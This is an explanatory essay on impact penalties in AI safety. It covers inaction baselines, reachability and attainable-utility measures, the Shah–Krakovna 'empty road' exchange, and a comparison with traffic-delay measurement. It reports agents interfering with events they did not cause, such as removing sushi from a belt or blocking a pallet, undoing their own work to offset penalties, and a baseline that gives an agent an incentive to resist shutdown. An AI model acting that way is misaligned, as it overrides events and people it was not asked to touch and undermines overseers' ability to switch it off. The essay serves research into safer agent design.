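# The empty-road problem: why inaction baselines produce perpetual impact penalties

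## How an impact penalty compares the world with a baseline

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the empty-road problem in 2020 as an objection to one way of measuring how much an agent affects the world. If you are driving and the measure compares the actual world with one in which the other drivers did nothing, the comparison road is always empty, because those drivers never left the garage. You therefore register an impact for as long as traffic keeps you from driving at 120 mph.

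The measure comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. Over many attempts it learns to maximize its total reward. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces those numbers, and anything the designer leaves out has no effect on the reward. Suppose a robot earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot will walk through the vase, because going around takes longer and the reward function has no term for vases.

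A designer who foresees that an agent might break a vase can penalise it for doing so, but nobody can list every object an agent might break. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of research questions in the field, proposed penalising change to the environment in general, so that the agent prefers the least disruptive way of doing its job.

Some changes are a necessary part of the task. An agent that makes an omelette, for example, has to break eggs. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, defined a side effect as a disruption that the agent doesn't need in order to achieve its objective (Krakovna 2018, *AI Safety*). Necessary changes are also the reason for using a penalty instead of a ban. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the designer wanted it, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

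### The penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at step $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action at that step, and $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task. The action leads to the actual next state, $s_{t+1}$, which the penalty compares with the baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between these two states as a number, and $\beta$ sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. With a sensible $\beta$, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the small gain from the shortcut, while the penalty for breaking eggs stays well below the reward for the omelette.

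An earlier version of this form appears in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), which gives a hypothetical AI the utility function $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ represents the goal, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ scales the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted $u$ to have an upper bound, so that a powerful system couldn't offset the penalty for an enormous impact with an enormous success. The later version separates the baseline from the deviation measure, so designers can choose each independently. According to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, that general form covers most proposals in the literature.

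The formula penalizes the agent at every step, which matters a great deal for the empty road. If the gap between the actual state and the baseline never closes, the agent receives the same penalty perpetually.

### Three baselines

The robot is in the room again, this time with a sandwich on a table. On step 1 the robot knocks over the vase. On step 2 it walks on while a person eats the sandwich, as the person would have done anyway. On step 3 the robot reaches the far wall. For now, the deviation is the number of these two objects, vase and sandwich, whose condition differs from the baseline. The robot's own position doesn't count.

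The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. It contains a whole vase and an uneaten sandwich at every step. The *initial inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start. In that world the vase is whole, but the sandwich is gone from step 2, because the person eats it whether or not the robot moves. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be had the agent skipped only its last action. That world has a whole vase on step 1 but a broken one on step 2, because by then the vase is already in pieces before the robot acts.

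| Baseline | Charge on step 1 | Charge on step 2 | Charge on step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 (vase) | 2 (vase, sandwich) | 2 (vase, sandwich) | 5 |
| Initial inaction | 1 (vase) | 1 (vase) | 1 (vase) | 3 |
| Stepwise inaction | 1 (vase) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for the effects of somebody else's lunch. The initial inaction baseline penalizes it only for what it did, but would repeat the penalty for the vase on step 4, step 5 and every step after. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline partly to stop that repetition. Repeated penalties can also lead to offsetting, where an agent undoes its own earlier work to get back to the baseline.

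"Doing nothing" in these definitions usually means taking a special action called the noop, which Krakovna and colleagues assume has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. With the stepwise baseline, comparing only the present states can miss delayed damage. For example, if a robot sets a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the vase is still whole when the robot lets go, and its fall is part of the baseline afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project the actual and baseline states forward under continued inaction and compare the projections, which they call inaction rollouts.

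### Deviation measures

Counting objects only works if somebody has said which objects matter. The measures in the research literature compare what the agent could still bring about. The building block is reachability, the ease of getting from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$ under a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state one step away has reachability 0.9, a state three steps away has about 0.73, and an unreachable state has 0.

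The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Its weakness is that it tops out. One broken vase already puts the baseline out of reach and costs the maximum of 1, so the next ninety-nine vases are free. Relative reachability repairs this by going through all $n$ possible states, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and averaging the losses in reachability:

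$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\, R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\right)$$

Krakovna and colleagues work this through for a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$, a state is either reachable or not. All four states are reachable from the intact room. After the first vase breaks, only two are reachable (the present one and the one with both broken), so the penalty relative to the intact room is 2/4. If both break, only one state is reachable and the penalty is 3/4, so breaking the second vase now adds 1/4.

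The attainable utility measure, which Turner and colleagues developed, replaces states with goals. Attainable utility is how well a given goal could be achieved from a given state. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for some goal the agent might have had, and $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward of type $r$ that the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues:

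$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\right|$$

The goals don't need to resemble anything a person wants. Turner and colleagues chose goals at random and still got cautious behaviour. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others.

Besides the switch from states to goals, the two formulas differ in how they treat gains. Relative reachability uses a *truncated difference*, which counts losses relative to the baseline but not gains. Attainable utility uses an *absolute difference*, which counts both. For example, a robot might have two goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the far wall, each of which gives a reward of 1, once, on completion. In the baseline the robot stands one step from the vase and three from the wall, so with a discount factor of 0.9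 the goals are worth 0.9 and 0.73. In the actual world it has walked through the vase and stands one step from the wall, so they are worth 0 and 0.9. The robot has lost 0.9 on the flowers and gained 0.17 on the wall. The truncated difference averages 0.9 and 0 to get 0.45, while the absolute difference averages 0.9 and 0.17 to get about 0.54. The extra 0.09 penalizes the robot for becoming better able to reach a goal, which matters on the empty road, where the missing option is a fast drive.

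### Why inaction became the usual baseline

On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna credited Armstrong and Levinstein with being the first to compare the world with one in which the AI doesn't act. In their version, the signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire that runs through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI has low impact if the world where the signal gets through is not too different from the world where it is blocked. The following year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested a comparison with a robot that just stands in place, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) described an inaction baseline as the common choice among existing approaches.

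The case for an inaction baseline rests on the baseline's purpose, which is to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020), Krakovna's username on the forum LessWrong, told a commenter that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. If somebody dies while the AI sits in its box, the death is terrible, but it isn't part of the AI's impact.

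Without the filter, the agent has a reason for *interference*, which means stopping changes it did not cause in order to keep the world at the baseline. Turner and colleagues point out that the starting-state baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for an interference incentive. The test removes the task reward, so that the agent gets only the side-effects term. The incentive exists if some policy $\pi_{int}$ then achieves a higher value from the initial state than the do-nothing policy $\pi'$ ($W_{\pi_{int}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$).

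The robot in the room fails that test under the starting-state baseline. If it has no task and stands still, it leaves the vase alone but still receives a penalty of 1 on each of steps 2 and 3 because the sandwich has been eaten. It can avoid this penalty by taking the sandwich first. Under the initial inaction baseline, standing still gives a penalty of 0, the lowest possible, while taking the sandwich gives a penalty of 1 on each of those steps.

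Krakovna and colleagues proved that their 2020 method, which uses an initial inaction baseline, gives no interference incentive in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result. Chance makes the problem harder, as in an example Krakovna gave on AXRP, where a human has a 10% probability of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the dish alone if the human was coming and should not destroy it otherwise, so averaging over the two futures gives the wrong comparison. She had no satisfactory way to handle this in the real world.

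### The sushi belt

The sushi comes from an experiment in the 2018 paper, set in a gridworld, a small simulated board of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or pushes it off the belt on the way.

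Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had nothing to gain from the sushi and mostly left it alone. With a starting-state baseline, the relative-reachability and attainable-utility agents took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every deviation measure.

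So a penalty meant to make the agent safer made it worse than no penalty. The researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best, so careless tuning doesn't explain the result. No value helped, probably because the paths are equally long. When interfering doesn't hurt the agent's performance on its task, even a slight penalty for the eaten dish can be enough to make it interfere.

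Unlike the other measures, unreachability produced no interference even with the starting-state baseline. On this board, the agent can't restore the starting arrangement whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum of 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choice. Krakovna called this an artefact on the AXRP podcast.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern on a different board, where a pallet slides towards a human and the agent can block it. Their attainable-utility agent with a starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, while the versions with initial-inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines let it pass. These agents planned with a perfect model of the board, so poor learning can't be the cause. Both groups built their boards to provoke interference, so the results show that a starting-state baseline can cause it, but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

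The vocabulary comes from these papers, published from 2018 to 2020, whose agents were tiny beside current AI systems. Parts of the approach have carried over. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but accepts arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test on language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harm rate among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Theoretical work also still uses the no-agent world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an AI's performance detrimental when it falls below the value that people would have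 attained had they never deployed the AI.

The formulas make "doing nothing" look better defined than it is. Lindner and colleagues note that an AI that was never turned on and an AI that takes the noop at every step are different baselines, because an agent's presence alone can change what happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping may not be passive at all. In a gridworld, the software defines the noop, and every episode has a first step from which to count inaction, but on a real road someone has to choose both the noop and the starting point.

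## The empty road and the drivers who never left the garage

The empty road came up in an argument about what people mean when they say that something had an impact on them. In April 2020, the Future of Life Institute published a podcast episode, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, with Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. The episode covered impact penalties among many other topics, and Shah, Krakovna and Alex Turner (the Turner of *Conservative Agency*) discussed impact in the forum comments under it.

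The discussion began when Shah corrected his claim on the podcast that your power never changes if your beliefs are good enough. After Krakovna pointed out a problem, he wrote that this was true of impact, not power. By impact he meant the change, from one moment to the next, in how well you can expect to do by your own goals. Someone who plans perfectly and foresees everything has already counted on every future reward, so their prospects change only when they collect one and it no longer lies ahead of them. Shah saw no sense in penalizing a quantity like that, and it made him slightly more pessimistic about other impact penalties too.

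Krakovna replied that the oddity came from his choice of baseline. He had compared a person's prospects with the same person's prospects a moment earlier, so his baseline was the previous state. She kept the idea of impact but put in a stepwise inaction baseline and an absolute difference:

$$\text{Impact}(s, a) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[V(s, a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s, \text{noop})]\,\right|$$

Here $V(s, a)$ is how well the person can do after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. Even a perfect planner can suffer an impact by this measure, because someone else's action can leave the planner worse off than if the other person had done nothing.

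Shah then gave his own view, which is that people find new information impactful when it changes how good they expect their future to be. On that view, the previous state is the natural baseline, because the change is relative to what they expected before they got the information.

### From the bus to the road

Krakovna agreed that the previous state is a suitable baseline for adding up everything that happened to a person, but not for finding out how much one agent did. In her example, person X steps on your foot and person Y steals your wallet on a crowded bus. Compared with the moment before you got on, you have a sore foot and no wallet. Compared with a ride on which X did nothing, the only difference is the sore foot, because Y takes the wallet either way. Compared with a ride on which Y did nothing, the only difference is the missing wallet.

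An impact penalty needs to measure a single agent's impact. If a designer penalized X for everything that went wrong on the bus, the penalty would include Y's theft of a wallet. X would then have a reason to police the other passengers, which is the same kind of interference as in the sushi example.

Shah answered with a driving example. He first used it against the stepwise baseline, under which all the other drivers fall unconscious at the wheel, and suggested measuring impact against what the person had expected the agent to do. Krakovna conceded that the stepwise baseline had problems and was probably not the final answer. She said she should have called inaction in general the natural choice, rather than the stepwise form specifically. Under the initial inaction baseline, the other drivers don't fall asleep at the wheel because they never left the garage. She added that this baseline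 also has faults, such as offsetting, and that it was an open question whether any baseline could meet every sensible criterion.

"Maybe?" Shah replied. He asked how anyone would decide where the inaction starts, then raised the objection about empty roads and the missing drive at 120 mph, writing that a constant feeling of impact "seems wrong". More broadly, he argued that every baseline is a counterfactual, a description of a world that didn't happen, and that counterfactuals are hard, so perhaps no natural baseline exists.

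### What the measure records on an ordinary commute

In this example, the other drivers are the agents, and you are the person they affect. In the baseline world, they take the noop while you remain free to drive as you like. You can do more in that world than in the actual one, because you can make a trip that is impossible in traffic, so the measure records a loss to you on every trip. If a designer turned the measure into a penalty, it would apply to the other drivers, not to you.

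Suppose your 10-mile commute takes 5 minutes at 120 mph and 15 minutes in ordinary traffic at 40 mph. On Wednesday, somebody crashes and the trip takes an hour longer.

| Day | Actual trip | Trip on the empty road | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Tuesday | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Wednesday (crash) | 75 minutes | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
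| Thursday | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

On Tuesday you left at the same time as on Monday, drove in the same traffic and arrived when you expected to, but the measure still records a loss of 10 minutes. It will do so every ordinary working day for as long as you have the job. Over a year of 250 working days with a single crash, the total is 2,560 minutes, and the day of the crash accounts for only 70 of them, less than 3%. Yet if somebody asked you at the end of that year how other drivers had affected you, you would probably talk about the crash.

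The example also works at ordinary speeds. If you would never go above 60 mph, the empty road saves you 5 minutes instead of 10, and the measure still records a loss every day. Which figure applies depends on whether the measure is based on what you could do or what you would do. Attainable utility and relative reachability are both based on what somebody could do, so they can count the loss of a 120 mph drive for a person who has never wanted one.

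### When a penalty never ends

The penalty is perpetual even though the gap between the actual road and the empty baseline road closes for a few hours each night, when the actual road is also empty. The gap opens again at rush hour. The penalty therefore applies at every step if a step is one commute, and keeps returning without end if a step is one minute.

Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards and penalties, multiplying by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. (This $\gamma$ is separate from $\gamma_r$, the factor inside the reachability formula.) If the gap is the same amount $d$ at every step, the total is

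$$S = d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \gamma^3 d + \dots$$

Multiplying both sides by $\gamma$ gives the same series without its first term, so $\gamma S = S - d$, and therefore

$$S = \frac{d}{1 - \gamma}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the discount weights over an infinite future, and it appears whenever someone adds up discounted effects with no final step. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026), which describes a way to learn what an agent's actions change, gives the same factor for the infinite-horizon version of its measure of future events.

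With one step per commute and $\gamma = 0.99$, the daily loss of 10 minutes adds up to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it adds up to 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Without discounting, the sum grows without limit.

A gap that closes gives a much smaller total. If roadworks add 10 minutes to your trip for five days and then finish, the discounted total is

$$d \cdot \frac{1 - \gamma^5}{1 - \gamma} \approx 49 \text{ minutes}$$

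at $\gamma = 0.99$. The extra hour from a crash on the first day costs 60. So normal traffic, in which nothing out of the ordinary ever happens, comes out more than sixteen times as bad as a crash that blocks the road for an hour. The ranking follows from one gap lasting and the other not, and it gets more lopsided as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The robot's broken vase also leads to a perpetual penalty, but a single action opened that gap, and nothing the robot does later can close it. Traffic continues because people choose to drive every morning, and they could close the gap tomorrow by staying at home. A perpetual penalty can therefore come from permanent damage or from an ordinary, ongoing activity.

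Changing the deviation measure doesn't help. A truncated difference ignores gains, but the missing fast drive is a loss. In the earlier formulas, take one goal, being at work, and count one step per minute with $\gamma_r = 0.99$. The goal has a reachability of $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$ on the empty road and $0.99^{15} \approx 0.860$ in traffic. The truncated difference is $\max(0,\ 0.951 - 0.860) = 0.091$, and the absolute difference is also 0.091. Truncation would change the result only if the goal were more reachable on the actual road than on the baseline road. Lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ makes each penalty smaller but doesn't stop the penalties.

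Designers still use the stepwise baseline to prevent repeated penalties, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025). This works for the vase, but on a busy road it reintroduces the problem of the comatose drivers.

Another possibility is to penalize the agent only once. Krakovna, posting as Vika, described a version in which the designer picks a random number of steps, $N$, runs the agent's policy and the inaction policy from the start for that many steps, and compares the two resulting states. On the commute, the states differ by 10 minutes whichever ordinary morning $N$ lands on, and the agent receives one penalty for that difference instead of an endless sum of them. But ordinary traffic still counts as an impact of 10 minutes, so this version doesn't address Shah's complaint about what counts as impact. It also requires a complete model of the environment, whereas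 the usual inaction rollouts only require a prediction of what happens after a noop.

### When does the inaction begin?

Shah's other difficulty is visible in the definition of the baseline. Lindner and colleagues write the initial inaction baseline at step $t$ as

$$T(s_t \mid s_0, \pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

which is the distribution over the states the world could be in at step $t$ if it began in state $s_0$ and the agent took the noop at every step from then on. For the stepwise version they replace $s_0$ with the previous state, $s_{t-1}$. Somebody computing the stepwise baseline needs to know only where things stood a moment ago. Somebody computing the initial inaction baseline needs $s_0$ and, as Vika notes, also the number of steps that have passed since then.

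In a gridworld, the software supplies both. An AI system outside a gridworld still has a reasonable candidate for step zero, its deployment date, since Krakovna compared the do-nothing baseline to the agent never being deployed. The man in the next lane has no step zero, because nobody deployed him and he has been acting his whole life.

The result depends heavily on when everybody else's inaction starts. If it starts at midnight, every car is in its garage, the road is empty in the morning and you lose 10 minutes. If it starts at ten past eight, while the cars are moving, the other drivers lose control of them, and you get the stepwise problem. If it starts before the road was built, there is no road and you have to walk the 10 miles. That takes 200 minutes at 3 mph, so you are 185 minutes better off in the actual world, even with its traffic. The same Monday commute yields a loss or a large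 gain depending on the starting date, and nothing in the situation determines which date to use. A truncated difference would ignore the gain, and an absolute difference would count the 185 minutes as impact.

A designer could also move the starting point as the agent acts. In her July 2020 post on baselines, Vika proposed restarting the inaction whenever the agent receives a reward for its task, provided that such rewards are rare. She meant this to stop agents from undoing a task they had just completed. Suppose we apply it to the other drivers and count each arrival as a reward. The baseline road is still empty, because the inaction always restarts with the car parked. When a driver parks at the office at nine, the inaction restarts, and in the new baseline the car stays there all day and all evening, so the road home is empty at half past five. The real driver still goes home, the inaction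 restarts in the garage, and the baseline road is empty again the next morning.

Shah raised this difficulty only as a problem for explaining what "impact" means to humans, and didn't think it troubled existing research. He wrote that the baseline "seems fine in the RL setting" (reinforcement learning), where the beginning of the episode is the obvious starting point. He expected that researchers would eventually stop relying on episodes and need another way to choose the starting point, but he thought it plausible that they could deal with the problem then.

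### Felt impact and impact to penalize

Those qualifications come between the question about starting points and the line about empty roads. Shah had already limited the scope of the driving example in an earlier comment, where he said he was looking for the natural baseline for predicting what humans would call impactful. He had no strong opinion on the right baseline for preventing a catastrophe by penalizing impact, though he thought the driving example counted against the stepwise baseline there too.

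Turner had made the same distinction before anyone raised the bus example. His theory was that people feel an impact when new observations change their estimate of how well things will go for them. In reinforcement learning, such a change is called the temporal-difference error, and a learning agent uses it to correct its predictions. Turner stressed that the theory describes when and how people feel affected, not how to build agents that affect people very little.

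On the commute, felt impact differs from the empty-road measure. After a few weeks in the job, you expect the trip to take 15 minutes. On Monday it does, so your estimate of the day doesn't change and you feel nothing. On Wednesday you are an hour late and feel it keenly. A measure of felt impact would record 0 and 60 minutes, while the empty-road measure records 10 and 70. By that standard Shah is clearly right, because people don't use the word "impact" to mean a fresh loss every morning from the existence of other cars.

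A baseline that describes people's reactions rather well can still produce an agent that resists shutdown, so a designer shouldn't necessarily build the penalty out of felt impact. The clearest evidence is a comment Turner made under Vika's post a few months later. Another commenter had suggested comparing outcomes with the current state, which is close to the baseline that Shah found natural for human feelings. Turner said that he liked that baseline a lot and regularly came back to it in his thoughts, but that it gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. At present the agent is running and could pursue any number of goals. If it lets somebody switch it off, it can pursue none of them, so a penalty measured against the present would be enormous.

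Shah moved partway toward this view during the exchange, writing in an edit to his original correction that Krakovna had convinced him to put less weight on intuitions about felt impact. Those intuitions take the perspective of someone affected by events, while an impact penalty is usually meant to address what an AI system's actions do to others.

The empty road would also be a poor standard for how the road ought to be, since a world where nobody else goes to work would be bad for you in ways that a fast commute wouldn't make up for. Marklund and colleagues distinguish between using a no-action world as a reference value, which tells you whether an AI's performance is good or bad, and using it as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour. They place the side-effects literature in the second group.

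### Aren't the other drivers slowing you down?

A good reply to Shah, which neither he nor Krakovna made in the exchange, is that the other drivers do slow you down. Without them you would reach work sooner every day, even though you have stopped noticing the delay. Perhaps the measure identifies causes correctly and is only a bad guide to what feels impactful.

Recent definitions of harm lend this reply some support. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it. By that test, the other drivers harm you every morning, because your trip would be 10 minutes shorter without them. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm similarly and measures it by how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under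 the alternative action. Its definition applies to actions that do better on average than the alternative but leave some individuals worse off. That fits rush hour well enough, because most people gain from being able to drive to work, but your trip still takes 10 minutes longer.

On the causal account, a decision harms a person if and only if it causes a harm, so you first have to specify which outcomes are harms. If you count any trip of more than 20 minutes as a harm, Wednesday's crash harmed you, but Monday's traffic only slowed you down. The reply therefore establishes only that the drivers cause a delay. The two accounts disagree about whether that delay belongs in a measure of impact.

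For a penalty, the practical question is what the daily 10 minutes would do to the agents who pay for it. A toy calculation gives an idea. Treat the other drivers as a single agent that earns a reward of 20 for getting to work, plus another 5 if it drives recklessly, and suppose that reckless driving always causes a crash like Wednesday's. Careful driving then leads to a recorded loss of 10, reckless driving to a loss of 70, and staying at home to a loss of 0. Subtracting $\beta$ times the loss from the reward gives these results:

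| Weight of the penalty | Stay at home | Drive carefully | Drive recklessly | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0 | 19.5 | 21.5 | Drive recklessly |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0 | 19 | 18 | Drive carefully |
| $\beta = 3$ | 0 | −10 | −185 | Stay at home |

The penalty still favors careful driving over careless driving. The daily 10 minutes counts against both, so it cancels out when the agent chooses between them. The agent drives carefully whenever the penalty on the remaining 60 minutes exceeds the 5 it would gain by driving carelessly ($\beta$ above about 0.083). The 10 minutes matters only when the agent decides whether to drive at all. Once $\beta$ rises above 2, the penalty for even careful driving exceeds its reward, and the agent stays in the garage. If the measure did not penalize ordinary traffic, a cautious designer could make $\beta$ as large as she liked and the agent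 would still drive.

The empty-road baseline is therefore usable in a penalty here, as long as $\beta$ stays within a certain range. That agrees with Shah's remark that it seems fine in reinforcement learning. But this result depends on the commuter receiving the reward every morning along with the penalty. An agent that earns its reward once but is penalized forever is worse off, because a long enough run of penalties can outweigh any single reward if the discounting is weak.

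The reply works less well for the word "drivers". On the bus, Krakovna could remove one passenger at a time and see who was responsible for what. But you would save the 10 minutes only if every other car vanished at once. Removing any one car would hardly change your trip, so it isn't obvious how much of the delay a designer should attribute to each driver.

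## Traffic delay measured against an empty road

For decades, traffic engineers have published a measure much like the one Shah objected to. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute regularly estimates the time Americans lose in traffic, using a road without congestion as the baseline. The newest edition, *2025 Urban Mobility Report* (Schrank, Albert and colleagues, 2025), puts the loss for 2024 at 63 hours per car commuter, the most the institute has recorded, up from 54 hours in 2019 and 20 in 1982. Across 494 urban areas, the delay totaled 9.8 billion hours, which together with wasted fuel cost $269 billion.

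Engineers call the baseline speed the free-flow speed. A University of Idaho page on traffic flow defines it as the speed at which cars travel when there is no traffic. Because this speed can't be observed directly on a road with no cars, the page uses the hypothetical example of a lone motorist driving a familiar stretch of freeway at a comfortable 70 mph. Shah's example also uses an empty road, but with a less reasonable speed of 120 mph.

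To calculate delay, the institute combines two kinds of data. As the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *2023 Urban Mobility Report Appendix A* (2023) explains, traffic volumes come from a federal database and speeds from the data company INRIX. The researchers match the two for each stretch of road, divide the day into 15-minute intervals and compare the average speed in each interval with the speed when few cars are about. In its work on Texas roads, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2025) uses overnight speeds for that comparison. The delay on one stretch in one interval is in effect

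$$D = nL\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{v_f}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of people travelling, $L$ is the length of the stretch, $v$ is the actual speed and $v_f$ is the free-flow speed. If you drive your 10-mile commute at 40 mph and the free-flow speed is 60 mph, you lose 5 minutes. Two such trips a day for 250 working days cost you about 42 hours, without a single crash or unusual delay.

### The dispute over free flow

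The measure's most persistent critic is Todd Litman, who founded the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada. He objects that free-flow speeds often exceed the speed limit. *Congestion Costing Critique* (Litman, 2021) reports that the 2012 edition used a baseline of 64.6 mph for Los Angeles freeways with 55 mph limits. Against that baseline, a driver who covers 10 miles at exactly 55 mph is counted as losing 1.6 minutes every time she makes the trip, even if she is alone on the road.

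Litman (2014), in *Is Traffic Speed Compliance A Congestion Cost?*, estimated that slowing to the legal limit made up about 60% of the congestion cost in Los Angeles, and probably a quarter to a half nationally. The national range is a guess extrapolated from Los Angeles and Miami, and Litman wrote that he lacked the data to test every road. The share also depends on how much traffic slows. At 40 mph, the driver loses 5.7 minutes over the 10 miles, and obeying the limit accounts for only 28% of that.

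A baseline above the speed limit has some merit, though. If a baseline describes what would happen by default, as Krakovna argued, it should use the speed people actually drive on an empty freeway rather than the speed limit, which is a rule about how fast they should drive.

Litman also quotes the economist Phil Goodwin, who objected in 2003 that the usual cost estimates keep traffic at its present volume but let every vehicle travel at congestion-free speed. "This situation could never exist in reality," Goodwin wrote. You could have a fast commute on an empty road if everybody else stayed at home. Your neighbour could have one too, but only if you stayed at home instead. Adding up everybody's losses therefore gives a total that could never be saved all at once.

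Critics have proposed several lower baselines. One is the speed limit. Another is the speed at which a road carries the most vehicles per hour, which is lower than free flow because fast cars need longer gaps between them. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute puts it at 35 to 50 mph on highways without junctions. Here is the commute from the previous section, with ordinary traffic at 40 mph and one crash a year that adds an hour:

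| Baseline | Loss on an ordinary day | Loss on the day of the crash | Loss over 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, 120 mph | 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 2,560 minutes |
| Free flow, 64.6 mph | 5.7 minutes | 65.7 minutes | 1,488 minutes |
| Speed limit, 55 mph | 4.1 minutes | 64.1 minutes | 1,083 minutes |
| Maximum flow, 40 mph | 0 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

The maximum-flow baseline avoids Shah's problem in this example only because ordinary traffic happens to move at the baseline speed. It records no delay on an ordinary day and a full hour on the day of the crash. In a city where ordinary traffic moves at 25 mph, the commute takes 24 minutes, and the baseline records a 9-minute delay every day.

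A third proposal is the economically efficient speed, which depends on how much drivers would pay for a faster trip. It has no row in the table because it depends on the value of each trip as well as on the road.

Published estimates also fall sharply under lower baselines. Litman cites a 2013 study for the New Zealand Transport Agency in which Ian Wallis and David Lupton put Auckland's congestion cost for 2006 at $250 million, a fifth of the $1,250 million measured against free flow. For Australia's major cities in 2005, a government bureau estimated the cost at $5.6 billion, based on what motorists would pay for faster travel, about half the free-flow estimate of $11.1 billion. Transport Canada's total for nine urban areas was $3.7 billion with a baseline of 70% of free-flow speed and $2.3 billion with a baseline of 50%.

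Litman's own alternative for the United States is harder to interpret because it changes two inputs. He reduces the report's $166 billion for 2017 to $88 billion by using 70% of free-flow speed as the baseline and cutting the value of an hour from $18.12 to $13.60. The lower hourly value alone would bring the total down to roughly $125 billion, so the lower baseline accounts for only about half of the reduction. Estimates can also differ when they share a baseline. INRIX's *Reference Speeds* describes a free-flow benchmark too, but the company's estimate for 2025 was only a little over $85 billion, as reported in SlashGear's *These US Cities Have The Worst Traffic, According To The Data*.

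### The case for free flow

Tim Lomax, then the report's lead author, published a response to Litman's critique, and Litman (2013), in *Congestion Costing Point-Counter-Point*, recommended reading the two together. Years earlier, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2005) saw a role for both free-flow and "target" conditions as baselines, with free flow suited to national comparisons. Targets reflect what a particular community expects of its roads, so they vary with place and time of day.

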